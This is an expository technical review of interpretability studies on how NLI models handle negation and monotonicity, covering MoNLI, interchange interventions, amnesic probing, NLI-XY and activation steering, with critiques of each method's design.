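To build MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues drew sentences at random from SNLI's training set, picked a noun in each, and looked up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet. They kept a replacement only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and gave a grammatical, coherent sentence. Each replacement produced two items, one for each order of the two sentences. In one pair about three children, "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers", but not the other way round.

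MoNLI has 2,678 items. In 1,202 of them the replaced noun is in the scope of "not", and in the other 1,476 nothing reverses the relation between the nouns. Each pair of sentences supplies one entailed and one neutral item, so random guessing gets about 50% accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. They then fine-tuned each model on some of the negated items and tested it on the rest. In the table, the CBOW model ignores word order, and the BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions.

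| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after fine-tuning | SNLI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

BERT's 2.2% is far below chance, so it evidently distinguished the more general noun from the more specific one but labelled the pairs as if "not" were absent. One reason may be that only 38 SNLI items have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suggest that even these items may not require this kind of inference.

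The fine-tuning used inoculation, with 1,002 negated items for training and 200 for testing. The two sets shared no replaced nouns, so memorising noun pairs would not help. BERT scored 90.0% on the test items, and its performance on SNLI barely dropped.

The test is narrow because 152 of its 200 items contain "dog" or "building". Every fine-tuning and test item contains "not", so a model could pass by reversing its answers on all sentences, negated or not. BERT's steady accuracy on SNLI counts against this explanation, but ESIM's fell by 31 points, which makes its 96.2% on negated items less convincing.

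### A short algorithm and a probe for its variable

Geiger and colleagues wrote down an algorithm, INFER, that labels every MoNLI item correctly:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns and store it in a variable called *lexrel*. The value is *forward* if the hypothesis noun is more general and *reverse* if it is more specific.
2. If the item contains "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

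An output of *forward* means entailment, and *reverse* means neutral. For the plants-and-flowers item, *lexrel* is *reverse* because flowers are a kind of plant. The "not" changes it to *forward*, so the label is entailment.

If BERT works this way, some part of its internal state should hold *lexrel*, and BERT should use that part to reach its answer. Geiger and colleagues looked for this variable at three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers, which gave 36 locations. The tokens were the premise noun, the hypothesis noun, and a marker at the start of the input whose final state the classifier uses for its answer. At each location they trained a small linear probe to predict *lexrel* and another to predict INFER's output.

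A probe can score well by memorising its training data, and Geiger and colleagues trained and evaluated these probes on the same items, namely all of MoNLI. They therefore added a control task, in which an identical probe has to learn labels assigned to the items at random. Random labels have nothing to do with meaning, so any success on them beyond guessing is memorisation. The difference is called *selectivity*:

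$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

With two labels, even a control probe that learns nothing scores about 50%, so selectivity can't go much above 50 points. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, memorisation could explain most of its accuracy.

The probes for *lexrel* had high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 locations, failing only at the marker's first two layers. The probes for INFER's output failed only at the marker's first four layers. *Lexrel* therefore becomes readable at the marker two layers before the answer does, which fits the order of steps in INFER. But probes can read *lexrel* almost everywhere, so their success doesn't show which of those locations the model uses it at, if any.

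### Swapping one vector

To find out whether BERT uses the information, Geiger and colleagues replaced part of its state on one item with the state from another. They call this an *interchange intervention*, or swap for short. Here is how it works for the plants-and-flowers item and an invented item about a pug:

1. Run BERT on "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". Here *lexrel* is *reverse*, and BERT answers "entailment".
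2. Run BERT on "The girl is walking a pug" and "The girl is walking a dog". Here *lexrel* is *forward*, and BERT again answers "entailment". Save the vector for "dog" at the third layer.
3. Run BERT on the item about plants again, but overwrite the third-layer vector for "flowers" with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with INFER's prediction. With *lexrel* changed to *forward*, the "not" in the item about plants makes the output *reverse*, so the answer should become "neutral".

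Both original answers are "entailment", so the swap would change nothing if the saved vector held only the answer to its own item. If the vector instead holds the relation between the nouns and BERT applies the negation afterwards, we would expect the answer to switch to "neutral".

For two items $i$ and $j$ and a location $L$, the general condition is

$$\mathrm{BERT}_{L(i) \to L(j)}(i) = \mathrm{INFER}_{lexrel(i) \to lexrel(j)}(i)$$

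The left side is BERT's output for item $i$ with the vector from item $j$ swapped in, and the right side is INFER's output for item $i$ with the value of *lexrel* from item $j$ swapped in.

Testing every pair of items at all 36 locations would have taken too much computing time, so Geiger and colleagues first tried a random selection of swaps at each location. They chose the most promising location, the hypothesis noun at the third layer, and ran a swap there for every ordered pair of items, about 7 million in total.

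They looked for subsets of MoNLI in which every swap between two items, in either direction, gave the answer that INFER predicts. Swaps that had no effect would still match INFER for half of all pairs, because half share the same *lexrel*. They therefore required each subset to contain both relations and some swaps that changed the answer.

Their search found four separate subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. The largest is 3.7% of MoNLI, and all four together are 9.1%. If each swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 items would have been below $10^{-8}$, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of lexical entailment and negation.

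The small percentages understate how often the swaps worked, because a single failure would have excluded an item. All 9,506 swaps between different items in the largest subset had to match. The share of all 7 million swaps that matched would be easier to interpret. But the largest subset contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific nouns. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign of a coherent region of meaning, but it could equally mean that BERT treats one family of nouns alike and has no single variable for all 69.

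They give four reasons why the match may extend further:

- They ran the full set of swaps at only one of the 36 locations.
- BERT may store *lexrel* in different places for different items.
- A whole vector may be too coarse a unit, since it holds other information besides *lexrel*. Later researchers returned to MoNLI with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns which part of the vector to swap.
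- Their search method was a shortcut and may have missed larger subsets.

These reasons show that the search was incomplete. They aren't evidence that a larger match exists.

### What the specific noun gives away

Reversing every item balances MoNLI's labels, but it leaves a clue in the hypotheses. Under "not", the entailed hypothesis always contains the more specific noun of the pair, and the neutral hypothesis the more general one. A classifier that could tell specific nouns from general ones would label most negated items correctly without the premise. Keeping the test nouns out of the training set doesn't prevent this, because the classifier could still use word frequency, for example, since "dalmatian" is much rarer than "dog".

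This argument is based on how Geiger and colleagues built the items, without a measured hypothesis-only score to support it. The clue would also fail for nouns in the middle of a hierarchy, such as "dog", which is the more specific noun when paired with "mammal" but the more general one when paired with "poodle".

The same ambiguity affects the swaps. The vector for "flowers" might encode that flowers are more specific than plants, as INFER requires, or only that "flowers" is a fairly specific word. Either would usually produce the same answers in MoNLI. Swaps between items with the same hypothesis noun would distinguish the two possibilities. For example, if one premise mentions a poodle, the other mentions an animal, and both hypotheses mention a dog, *lexrel* differs between the items but the specificity of "dog" does not.

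Geiger and colleagues found that a randomly initialised BERT, with no pretraining or SNLI training, scored 62.3% on the negated test items after fine-tuning on the negated training items. It had never seen the test nouns replaced in training and had no prior knowledge of their meanings. The researchers read the score as a sign of artefacts. One possible source is word length in tokens. BERT splits rare words into several tokens, and specific nouns tend to be rarer, so hypotheses with the specific noun may often be longer.

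However, ESIM without pretrained word vectors scored 35.5% in the same test, which is even further from 50%. Most test items involve one of two nouns, so an accidental preference for one kind of word could push a score well above or below 50%. The 62.3% is weak evidence for a specificity clue. Fine-tuning a pretrained BERT on the hypotheses alone would be a much better test.

### Phrases, quantifiers and unused information

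INFER has only one intermediate variable. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a dataset that needs many more. Its sentences follow a template with two quantifiers (such as "every", "some" or "no") and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread." A program based on natural logic computes the labels first for words, then for phrases and then for the whole sentence. Each phrase therefore has a relation that a model might store.

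A fine-tuned BERT scored 88.5% on the hardest version of the test, while a BiLSTM scored 46.3%. Without extra training items that labelled the relations between phrases, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The training thus pushed BERT towards the intermediate steps that the researchers later looked for.

Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 items that the model had labelled correctly and ran swaps for all one million ordered pairs, testing one phrase relation at a time. For almost every relation, BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial subset, but the BiLSTM's subsets were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the two object phrases was the fourth layer, at the position of the premise's object adjective. Probes detected the same relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

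A small network in the same paper shows how this can happen. It receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes three hidden values:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k$$

The output is $h_2$. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs, $i + j$, perfectly from $h_1$, but a swap shows that the network never uses $h_1$. Given the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the network used the sum in $h_1$, replacing $h_1$ with its value from the input (4, 5, 6) would change the output to $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, but the output is still 6.

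A model can also answer correctly without following the predicted internal steps. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), BERT models trained on additional MQNLI items had excellent accuracy but very low *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. When models were also trained to match these predictions after swaps at the sixth layer or a later one, accuracy and IIA were both nearly perfect. A high IIA after such training shows that BERT can implement the algorithm, but ordinary fine-tuning may lead it to a different solution.

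### Separating the context from the word pair

The only word in MoNLI that reverses the direction of entailment is "not". Rozanova and colleagues tested a large RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and found that it also fails in other downward monotone contexts. The model scored 95.2% on MoNLI's upward items and 5.3% on its downward items. On MED, whose downward contexts are more varied, it scored 82.1% and 25.8%.

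They then trained models to classify contexts as upward or downward monotone, using sentences with an "x" in place of a noun, such as "Every x laughed". Several transformers learned this almost perfectly and did well on new contexts. Failure on downward items therefore doesn't mean that such models can't learn to recognise a downward context.

Training RoBERTa on HELP, an automatically generated set of monotonicity items, raised its accuracy on downward MoNLI items to 98.7%. But its accuracy fell to 64.5% on upward MED items and from 93.1% to 74.4% on SNLI. Training it on the context task before HELP made the SNLI drop smaller, to 82.3%.

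To examine the two features separately, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, built a dataset called NLI-XY. They collected sentence contexts from MED and HELP, took word pairs mostly from MoNLI, and inserted many word pairs into each context. Every item has a label for the context's monotonicity and one for the relation between the words, and the two determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis:

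| Context | Hypothesis noun more general | Hypothesis noun more specific | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward monotone | entailment | not entailment | not entailment |
| Downward monotone | not entailment | entailment | not entailment |

The test set has 5,356 items, almost evenly divided between upward and downward contexts, and shares no contexts or word pairs with the training set. Because the same word relations occur in both kinds of context, a probe can't infer monotonicity from the relation. This design produces some very odd sentences, such as "I did not swim in a person." The hypotheses may also reveal the label, much as MoNLI's do, since a specific noun in a downward context usually indicates entailment.

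Rozanova and colleagues trained linear probes on the final-layer vectors of the two inserted words. Their control tasks used random labels, which were fixed for each word pair across all contexts when testing the relation, and for each context across all word pairs when testing monotonicity. A probe that merely memorised word pairs or contexts would do well on these controls and so have low selectivity.

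Models trained only on MultiNLI encoded monotonicity weakly, and fine-tuning on HELP strengthened this encoding. A later study, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), reports comparable figures for probes on the start marker. Probes on the RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI predicted monotonicity with 75% accuracy, which rose to 88% after training on HELP. Their accuracy on the word relation stayed at about 80%. Always giving the most common answer would score about 51% for monotonicity and 40% for the word relation.

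### Removing a feature, or keeping nothing else

In the 2023 study, Rozanova and colleagues tested whether the models use these features by deleting them. The method, *amnesic probing*, works on the marker's final state, just before the classifier:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Find the directions in the state that the probe relies on, and set the state's component along them to zero.
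3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until new probes do no better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the reduced state to the model's classifier and measure its accuracy on NLI-XY.

If $R_k$ is the projection onto the directions that probe $k$ finds, the reduced state is

$$Px = \big(I - (R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_n)\big)\,x$$

They removed monotonicity, the word relation, the combination of the two, and the gold label. The table gives the change in accuracy on NLI-XY, in percentage points.

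| RoBERTa trained on | Accuracy before | Relation removed | Monotonicity removed | Combination removed | Gold label removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 57% | +9.0 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 80% | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| MultiNLI, then two further rounds | 80% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −16.5 |

The word relation and the context together determine the label. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing fails here. They reject the usual interpretation of its results, which would be that most of these models use neither feature.

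By the last layer, a model may already have combined the relation and the context into an answer, which could explain the results of the first two removals. Removing these features at that point needn't change the answer, even if the model needed both earlier.

Removing gold-label information from the RoBERTa trained on HELP lowered the probe's accuracy on the label from 78% to 41%, yet the model still classified 78% of the items correctly. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the removal deletes too few directions from a high-dimensional state with redundant information. But if a linear probe could read the redundant copies, the later probes should have found them and the procedure should have continued.

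They also argue that information in a nonlinear form doesn't matter, because the model's own classifier is linear. Their result makes this doubtful, since a linear classifier applied to the reduced state would be much like the linear probes that had just failed, and should have failed too. The standard RoBERTa design has a nonlinear hidden layer between the marker's final state and the label scores, which could recover information that the probes missed. Or the probes, trained on only a few thousand items, may have missed directions that the classifier had learned from MultiNLI's much larger training set.

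Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite operation, which they call *mnestic probing*. It keeps only the directions that the probes found, so the classifier receives $(I - P)x$. As they added these directions step by step, accuracy rose quickly for the gold label, the combined feature and the word relation. For monotonicity, it rose not much faster than with random directions. The random controls were erratic, and as few as three random directions sometimes restored a model's full accuracy.

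Rozanova and colleagues regard mnestic probing as more informative, but its result for the word relation needs careful interpretation. In the NLI-XY test set, a classifier given only the relation could score at most 60%, because the label also depends on the context. One given only the monotonicity could score 59.5%, the same as always answering "not entailment". If accuracy is well above 60% when only the relation's directions are kept, those directions must also encode something else, most likely the label. They acknowledge that the directions a probe selects may include correlated features. The slow rise in accuracy for monotonicity is also what we'd expect from a model that uses monotonicity, since monotonicity alone doesn't help to predict the label.

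### Changing the input and counting changed answers

Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, changed the model's input rather than its internal state. In samples of 400 NLI-XY items, they replaced either the whole context or the whole word pair. The replacement changes the gold label in half of the designs. In the examples, a slash separates the premise noun from the hypothesis noun.

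| Replaced | Label should change? | Number of replacements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| context | yes | 14,270 | You can't live without fruit / strawberries. | All fruit / strawberries study English. |
| context | no | 20,910 | He has no interest in seafood / oysters. | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters. |
| word pair | yes | 22,640 | There's a cat on the pc / machine. | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree. |
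| word pair | no | 25,960 | There are no students / first-year students yet. | There are no people / women yet. |

These replacements are far from minimal edits. Replacing a context changes nearly every word, so a changed answer could be due to any of them. The design deals with this by comparison. For each set $S$ of replacements, Rozanova and colleagues compute the share that change the model's answer from $y$ to a different answer $y'$:

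$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{S} \mathbf{1}[y \neq y']$$

If a model responds to monotonicity, and not just to unfamiliar wording, its answer should change more often when the new context has a different monotonicity than when it has the same one. The share of answers that change when the monotonicity differs measures the model's *sensitivity* to relevant changes. The share that change when the monotonicity stays the same should be close to zero, and a low value means the model is *robust* to irrelevant changes.

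The RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI failed this test for contexts. Its answer changed no more often when the new context should have changed the label than when it should not have. A probe could still read monotonicity from the same model's final state with 75% accuracy, so the information was present but had little effect on the answer. Training a RoBERTa on several more NLI datasets brought no improvement, whereas fine-tuning on HELP produced the highest sensitivity to context. HELP's benefit therefore doesn't come merely from more training data.

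The next table gives the results for word pairs. Its last column shows accuracy on MultiNLI's matched genres, with neutral and contradiction counted as one label. BART is another pretrained transformer, and InfoBERT was trained on three NLI datasets.

| Model | Answer changed when it should | Answer changed when it should not | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 61.3% | 34.3% | 94.1% |
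| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 75.4% | 27.6% | 66.8% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 61.8% | 34.2% | 94.0% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 76.6% | 26.8% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa, four NLI datasets | 68.2% | 29.4% | 93.6% |
| InfoBERT | 67.4% | 29.1% | 94.3% |

Even the best of these models changed its answer after more than a quarter of the replacements that should have made no difference. The models with the best results here are also the worst on MultiNLI, where RoBERTa trained on HELP scored barely more than the roughly 65% it would get by always answering "not entailment". High benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles monotonicity, but the HELP-trained models aren't better at inference in general.

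Rozanova and colleagues conclude that training on HELP improves how models treat word pairs as well as contexts. Their earlier probing study had suggested otherwise, because probes for the word relation did slightly worse after RoBERTa was trained on it. The studies disagree partly because the later one's measure counts any changed answer, correct or not, and its result for word pairs also depends on how a model treats the context.

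A model that always answers as if the context were upward monotone can appear insensitive to the word pair, although its mistake concerns the context. In a downward context, the pair "fruit" and "raspberries" should give entailment and the unrelated pair "computer" and "pomegranate" should not, but the model answers "not entailment" for both. If HELP corrects that mistake, sensitivity to word pairs rises even if the model's ability to identify word relations stays the same. The improved robustness is better evidence for Rozanova and colleagues' conclusion. A model that consistently ignored the context but identified every word relation would never change its answer when a new word pair had the same relation, so better use of the context alone doesn't explain why such changes became rarer.

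The studies also include BERT models trained on SNLI, but their scores are hard to trust. In the study that introduced the context task, one of these models scored 41% on SNLI, while Geiger and colleagues' BERT scored 91% after training on the same dataset. In an earlier version of the causal-effects study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas warn that pretrained NLI models order their labels differently and encourage others to check the results. Mixed-up labels would explain the 41% score.

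The 2023 version also describes an effect that the four designs don't isolate. A model might recognise that the hypothesis noun is more general and therefore answer "entailment", whatever the context. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa does this when fine-tuned only on MultiNLI. Its scores of 95% on MoNLI's upward items and 5% on the downward items are close to what that rule would produce.

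## Directions for six semantic operations in decoder-only models

Studies of fine-tuned encoders looked for the features that determine a label, such as the relation between two nouns. Aljaafari and colleagues instead studied whether models without NLI fine-tuning distinguish edits that lead to the same label, such as negating a verb and replacing it with an antonym.

### Six kinds of edit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dataset's 1,800 minimal pairs, 300 for each of six semantic operations. The two items in a pair share a premise, which should entail the original hypothesis but not the edited one.

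| Operation | Edit to the hypothesis | Illustration | Intended label | Median tokens before | Median tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | negate the main verb | hired → did not hire | contradiction | 6 | 8 |
| Antonymy | replace a word with its opposite | completed → abandoned | contradiction | 5 | 5 |
| Quantification | replace a quantifier with a very different one | some → no | contradiction | 10 | 11 |
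| Abstraction | replace a term with a more general one | engineers → staff | neutral | 9 | 11 |
| Specification | replace a term with a more specific one | engineers → software engineers | neutral | 6 | 6 |
| Co-hyponymy | replace a term with another from the same category | violin → guitar | neutral | 8 | 8 |

The paper reports no human check of the labels, and no validation of the pairs other than Claude's own checklist and the automatic search for missing fields.

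Such a check would probably have caught the wrong label in the paper's abstraction example, where "hired new staff" still follows from the premise. The mistake seems to come from how the paper defines abstraction. An appendix classes it as reverse entailment, but in natural logic reverse entailment goes from a general term to a more specific one. Many of the 300 abstraction pairs may therefore have the wrong label.

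A second fault is that many abstraction edits probably change more than the noun, since replacing one noun with a more general one should not make a typical hypothesis two tokens longer. The neutral label for co-hyponymy is also disputable, because the two terms often exclude each other.

### Four directions for each operation

Aljaafari and colleagues ran the pairs through Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which have between 28 and 36 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which the next layer takes as input. The researchers recorded the outputs of both components and the residual stream.

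Subtracting the states of each pair gave up to 300 activation differences $\Delta_o$ for operation $o$, each a list of 2,048 to 3,072 numbers. To summarise them, the researchers used *singular value decomposition* (SVD):

1. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix.
2. Subtract the average difference from every row.
3. Find the direction along which the rows now vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most, and so on.
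4. Keep the first four directions. Together they form the operation's *subspace*.

The second step subtracts the average difference, which removes the effect that all the edits share. Suppose four negation pairs give the differences (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 3) and (10, −3). Their average, (10, 0), is the shared effect. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the first direction that SVD finds is (0, 1), perpendicular to the shared effect.

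Subtracting the average therefore removes the shared operation effect $\delta_o$, so the subspace describes how instances of an operation differ from one another. The paper describes the SVD directions as axes of variation around the average but still calls the result the operation's subspace.

In real data, the average difference and the first SVD direction can overlap, for example when an edit moves some items further than others along the same line. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, ranged from 0.46 for quantification to 0.81 for specification.

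### How selective the subspaces are

If an operation has a subspace of its own, its differences should extend further into that subspace than the differences of other operations do. The *selectivity ratio* measures this:

$$\rho_o = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert \mathrm{proj}_{S_o} \Delta_o \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert \mathrm{proj}_{S_o} \Delta_{o'} \rVert^2 \text{ over all other operations } o'}$$

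The projection $\mathrm{proj}_{S_o}$ keeps only the part of a difference that lies in the subspace $S_o$. A ratio of 1 means the subspace responds no more to its own operation than to the others. The table shows the highest selectivity in any layer, averaged over operations, and a linear classifier's best accuracy at identifying which of the six operations produced a difference.

| Model | Selectivity: residual stream | Selectivity: attention | Selectivity: feed-forward | Accuracy: residual stream | Accuracy: attention | Accuracy: feed-forward |
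|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 94.4% | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 94.9% | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.16 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 98.9% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.35 | 1.70 | 2.07 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 84.8% |

All twelve selectivity scores exceed what random four-direction subspaces would typically give ($p \leq 0.005$), but most are modest. A ratio of 1.34 means that, in an operation's subspace, other operations score about three quarters as high as the operation itself.

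Abstraction had the highest average selectivity (2.13), followed by quantification (1.96), co-hyponymy (1.88) and specification (1.21). Negation averaged 1.03, and both negation and antonymy fell below 1 in several cases.

This ranking is less informative than it looks because an operation's score depends on the length of its activation differences. Aljaafari and colleagues chose a ratio so that the size of the activations would not affect the score. This works for comparing layers, where the numerator and denominator grow together, but not for comparing operations. If every abstraction difference were twice as long, abstraction's score would quadruple even though its subspace stayed the same. Abstraction edits add words and may change more than one thing, so their differences may be longer. The comparison with random subspaces partly accounts for this, because longer differences raise the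 ratio there too, but it does not correct the ranking of operations.

The scores may also be too high if the ratio was computed on the same pairs used to find the directions. SVD picks the directions along which an operation's own differences vary most, which gives those differences an advantage that they don't have in random subspaces. Finding the directions with half of the pairs and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage.

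### What the classifier may be reading

The classifier was tested on activation differences that were not in its training data, and its accuracy is far above the 16.7% expected from guessing. It is also far above the 33% expected from a classifier given only the label (contradiction or neutral), since three operations share each label. The activation differences therefore contain more information than the label, as Aljaafari and colleagues conclude.

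They may contain little more than the edited words. Negation adds "not", quantification swaps words such as "some" and "no", and antonymy items have unusually short hypotheses. A classifier could identify these operations without any information about how the edit affects the inference. The baseline doesn't test this, because it projects the same differences onto random directions. It shows that the SVD directions carry more information about the operation than random ones, but not what kind of information.

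The concern is more serious because the classifier can succeed at a very early layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 95.9% comes from the feed-forward output of layer 1, the second of 36 layers. To see when the answer emerges, Aljaafari and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer. They found almost no evidence for the new label in Qwen3-1.7B and Phi-3-mini until 60% to 70% of the way through the network, and in Qwen2.5-3B the evidence rose sharply only in the last quarter. The classifier can therefore identify the kind of edit in Qwen2.5-3B long before the logit lens shows clear evidence of the answer.

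Early information about words doesn't rule out a later representation of the operation. To separate the two, researchers could train a classifier on the edited words alone and see how much the internal states add. They could also test on words that never occurred in training, as Geiger and colleagues did with the nouns in MoNLI. The second test would be easy for antonyms and harder for negation, which has few markers.

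### Steering the answer

To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, Aljaafari and colleagues added them to the residual stream. They compared two directions for each operation. The *mean shift*, used in contrastive activation addition, is the average activation difference. The *principal direction* is the first of the four SVD directions.

In forward steering, the model receives an item with the original hypothesis, and the added direction should change its answer from entailment to the operation's label. The table gives the percentage of items whose answer changed this way at the best layer and strength. The last row gives the unweighted mean of each column. Gemma-3-4B is missing because neither direction changed its answers at a rate much above zero.

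| Operation and target label | Phi-3-mini: mean shift | Phi-3-mini: principal | Qwen2.5-3B: mean shift | Qwen2.5-3B: principal | Qwen3-1.7B: mean shift | Qwen3-1.7B: principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, contradiction | 96 | 56 | 6 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Antonymy, contradiction | 78 | 74 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Quantification, contradiction | 26 | 30 | 22 | 68 | 42 | 12 |
| Abstraction, neutral | 58 | 14 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
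| Specification, neutral | 46 | 8 | 96 | 96 | 4 | 6 |
| Co-hyponymy, neutral | 16 | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| Average | 53 | 32 | 57 | 46 | 24 | 8 |

Inverse steering starts from the edited hypothesis and is meant to undo the edit. Averaged over operations, the mean shift succeeded for 61% of items in Phi-3-mini, 67% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B, while the principal direction succeeded for 39%, 65% and 74%, respectively. Across both kinds of steering, the mean shift's success rate was 6.6 percentage points higher than the principal direction's, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.157$).

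These rates show that the directions can change a model's answers, but they probably overstate how reliably the directions do so. Each rate is the best result across three strengths and about 30 layers. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each was measured on only 50 items.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose a layer and steering strength on one set of examples and tested that setting, unchanged, on new ones, which avoids picking the best result after the fact. Across four chat models and seven behaviours, such as flattering the user, the effects on the new examples closely matched those on the first set (rank correlation 0.945). A high rate at the best setting is therefore not necessarily luck, but the NLI results still need to be confirmed on new examples in the same way.

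The principal directions also have an arbitrary sign, because SVD does not distinguish $v$ from $-v$. Unless the researchers fixed the sign by some rule, about half of the principal directions might push the wrong way. The antonymy results in Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation, since a reversed sign would make both forward and inverse steering fail. The mean shift succeeded for 100% of items in forward steering and 92% in inverse steering, while the principal direction succeeded for 0% and 2%.

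### Interference between operations

Aljaafari and colleagues also applied each operation's principal direction to items from the other five. For each combination, they measured how much more often the answer changed than it did with a random direction of the same length, and they call this excess *contamination*.

Most values were close to zero. The five largest, averaged over all layers and all four models, were:

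| Direction taken from | Applied to items for | Excess changes (percentage points) | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Antonymy | 11.2 | no |
| Specification | Quantification | 9.5 | no |
| Co-hyponymy | Antonymy | 8.3 | no |
| Quantification | Abstraction | 8.1 | no |
| Specification | Abstraction | 7.6 | yes |

Specification had moderate selectivity but interfered most with other operations. Negation interfered least, even though its selectivity was close to 1. Steering along the main direction of a selective subspace may therefore still affect other operations.

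Averaging across models and layers makes the interference, which the paper calls "sparse", look smaller than it is. Gemma contributes almost nothing to these values, so without it the largest would be about 15 points. The average also includes layers where steering may have no effect on any operation. In Qwen2.5-3B, 20 of the 30 combinations exceeded 7 points, compared with 12 in Phi-3-mini and 6 in Qwen3-1.7B.

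Aljaafari and colleagues conclude from these experiments that models represent semantic operations in partly distinct but overlapping subspaces. They think the models encode "in part" how a hypothesis relates to its premise, as well as which label applies.

### Operation or label

The steering results are ambiguous because each operation has a single target label. A direction that represented only "contradiction" could produce the intended answer for negation, antonymy and quantification. In inverse steering, the label to restore is entailment for all six operations, so one "entailment" direction could produce the intended answer for every item.

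Aljaafari and colleagues report four additional analyses to address this confound.

Classifiers trained to distinguish the three contradiction operations from one another averaged 54% accuracy, and those trained on the three neutral operations averaged 66%, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the differences contain information beyond the label, though the edited words could again explain the result.

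The scores are surprisingly low given the six-way results. Even the weakest six-way classifier was wrong on only 15.2% of the differences. If all its errors fell on the three contradiction operations, it would get 69.6% of the contradiction differences right, which is more than the 68.7% scored by the best classifier restricted to contradictions. The two analyses must therefore have used different layers or features. The restricted analysis, which produced the much lower scores, is the one that controls for the label.

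They estimated a subspace for the label and removed it from every difference. Average selectivity then rose from 1.19 to 2.84, which they interpret as operation-specific structure becoming more concentrated. But the label subspace contained most of the variance, so little remained. If they fitted and scored the new subspaces on the same pairs, SVD could have picked up accidental patterns in what remained, raising selectivity even if little of it reflected the operation.

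In some models, a classifier best predicts the label and the operation at different layers, while in others the best layers are the same. Aljaafari and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this comparison.

Interference between operations with the same label was no stronger than between operations with different labels. In Qwen2.5-3B, both averaged 10 points. This suggests that the directions carry more than the label, because otherwise a direction from one contradiction operation should work well on items for another.

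Only the last analysis involves steering. Its result counts against the simplest version of the label explanation, but it uses the principal directions, whose signs may be arbitrary. If one contradiction direction pointed towards the label and another away from it, their effects would differ even if both encoded only the label. The mean shift would have been a better choice because it has a definite sign.

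The steering table offers some further evidence against a pure label direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mean shift for antonymy produced "contradiction" for every item, but the shift for negation did so for only 6%. Three copies of the same label direction should have had more similar effects, unless the items differ in how easily their answers change.

Aljaafari and colleagues do not report steering with the label component removed from the direction. A more informative experiment would use items for which the operation and the label predict different answers:

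| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | If the direction carries negation | If it carries "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company hired nobody. | The company hired engineers. | contradiction | changes to entailment | stays contradiction |
| The company opened an office. | The company hired engineers. | neutral | stays neutral | changes to contradiction |

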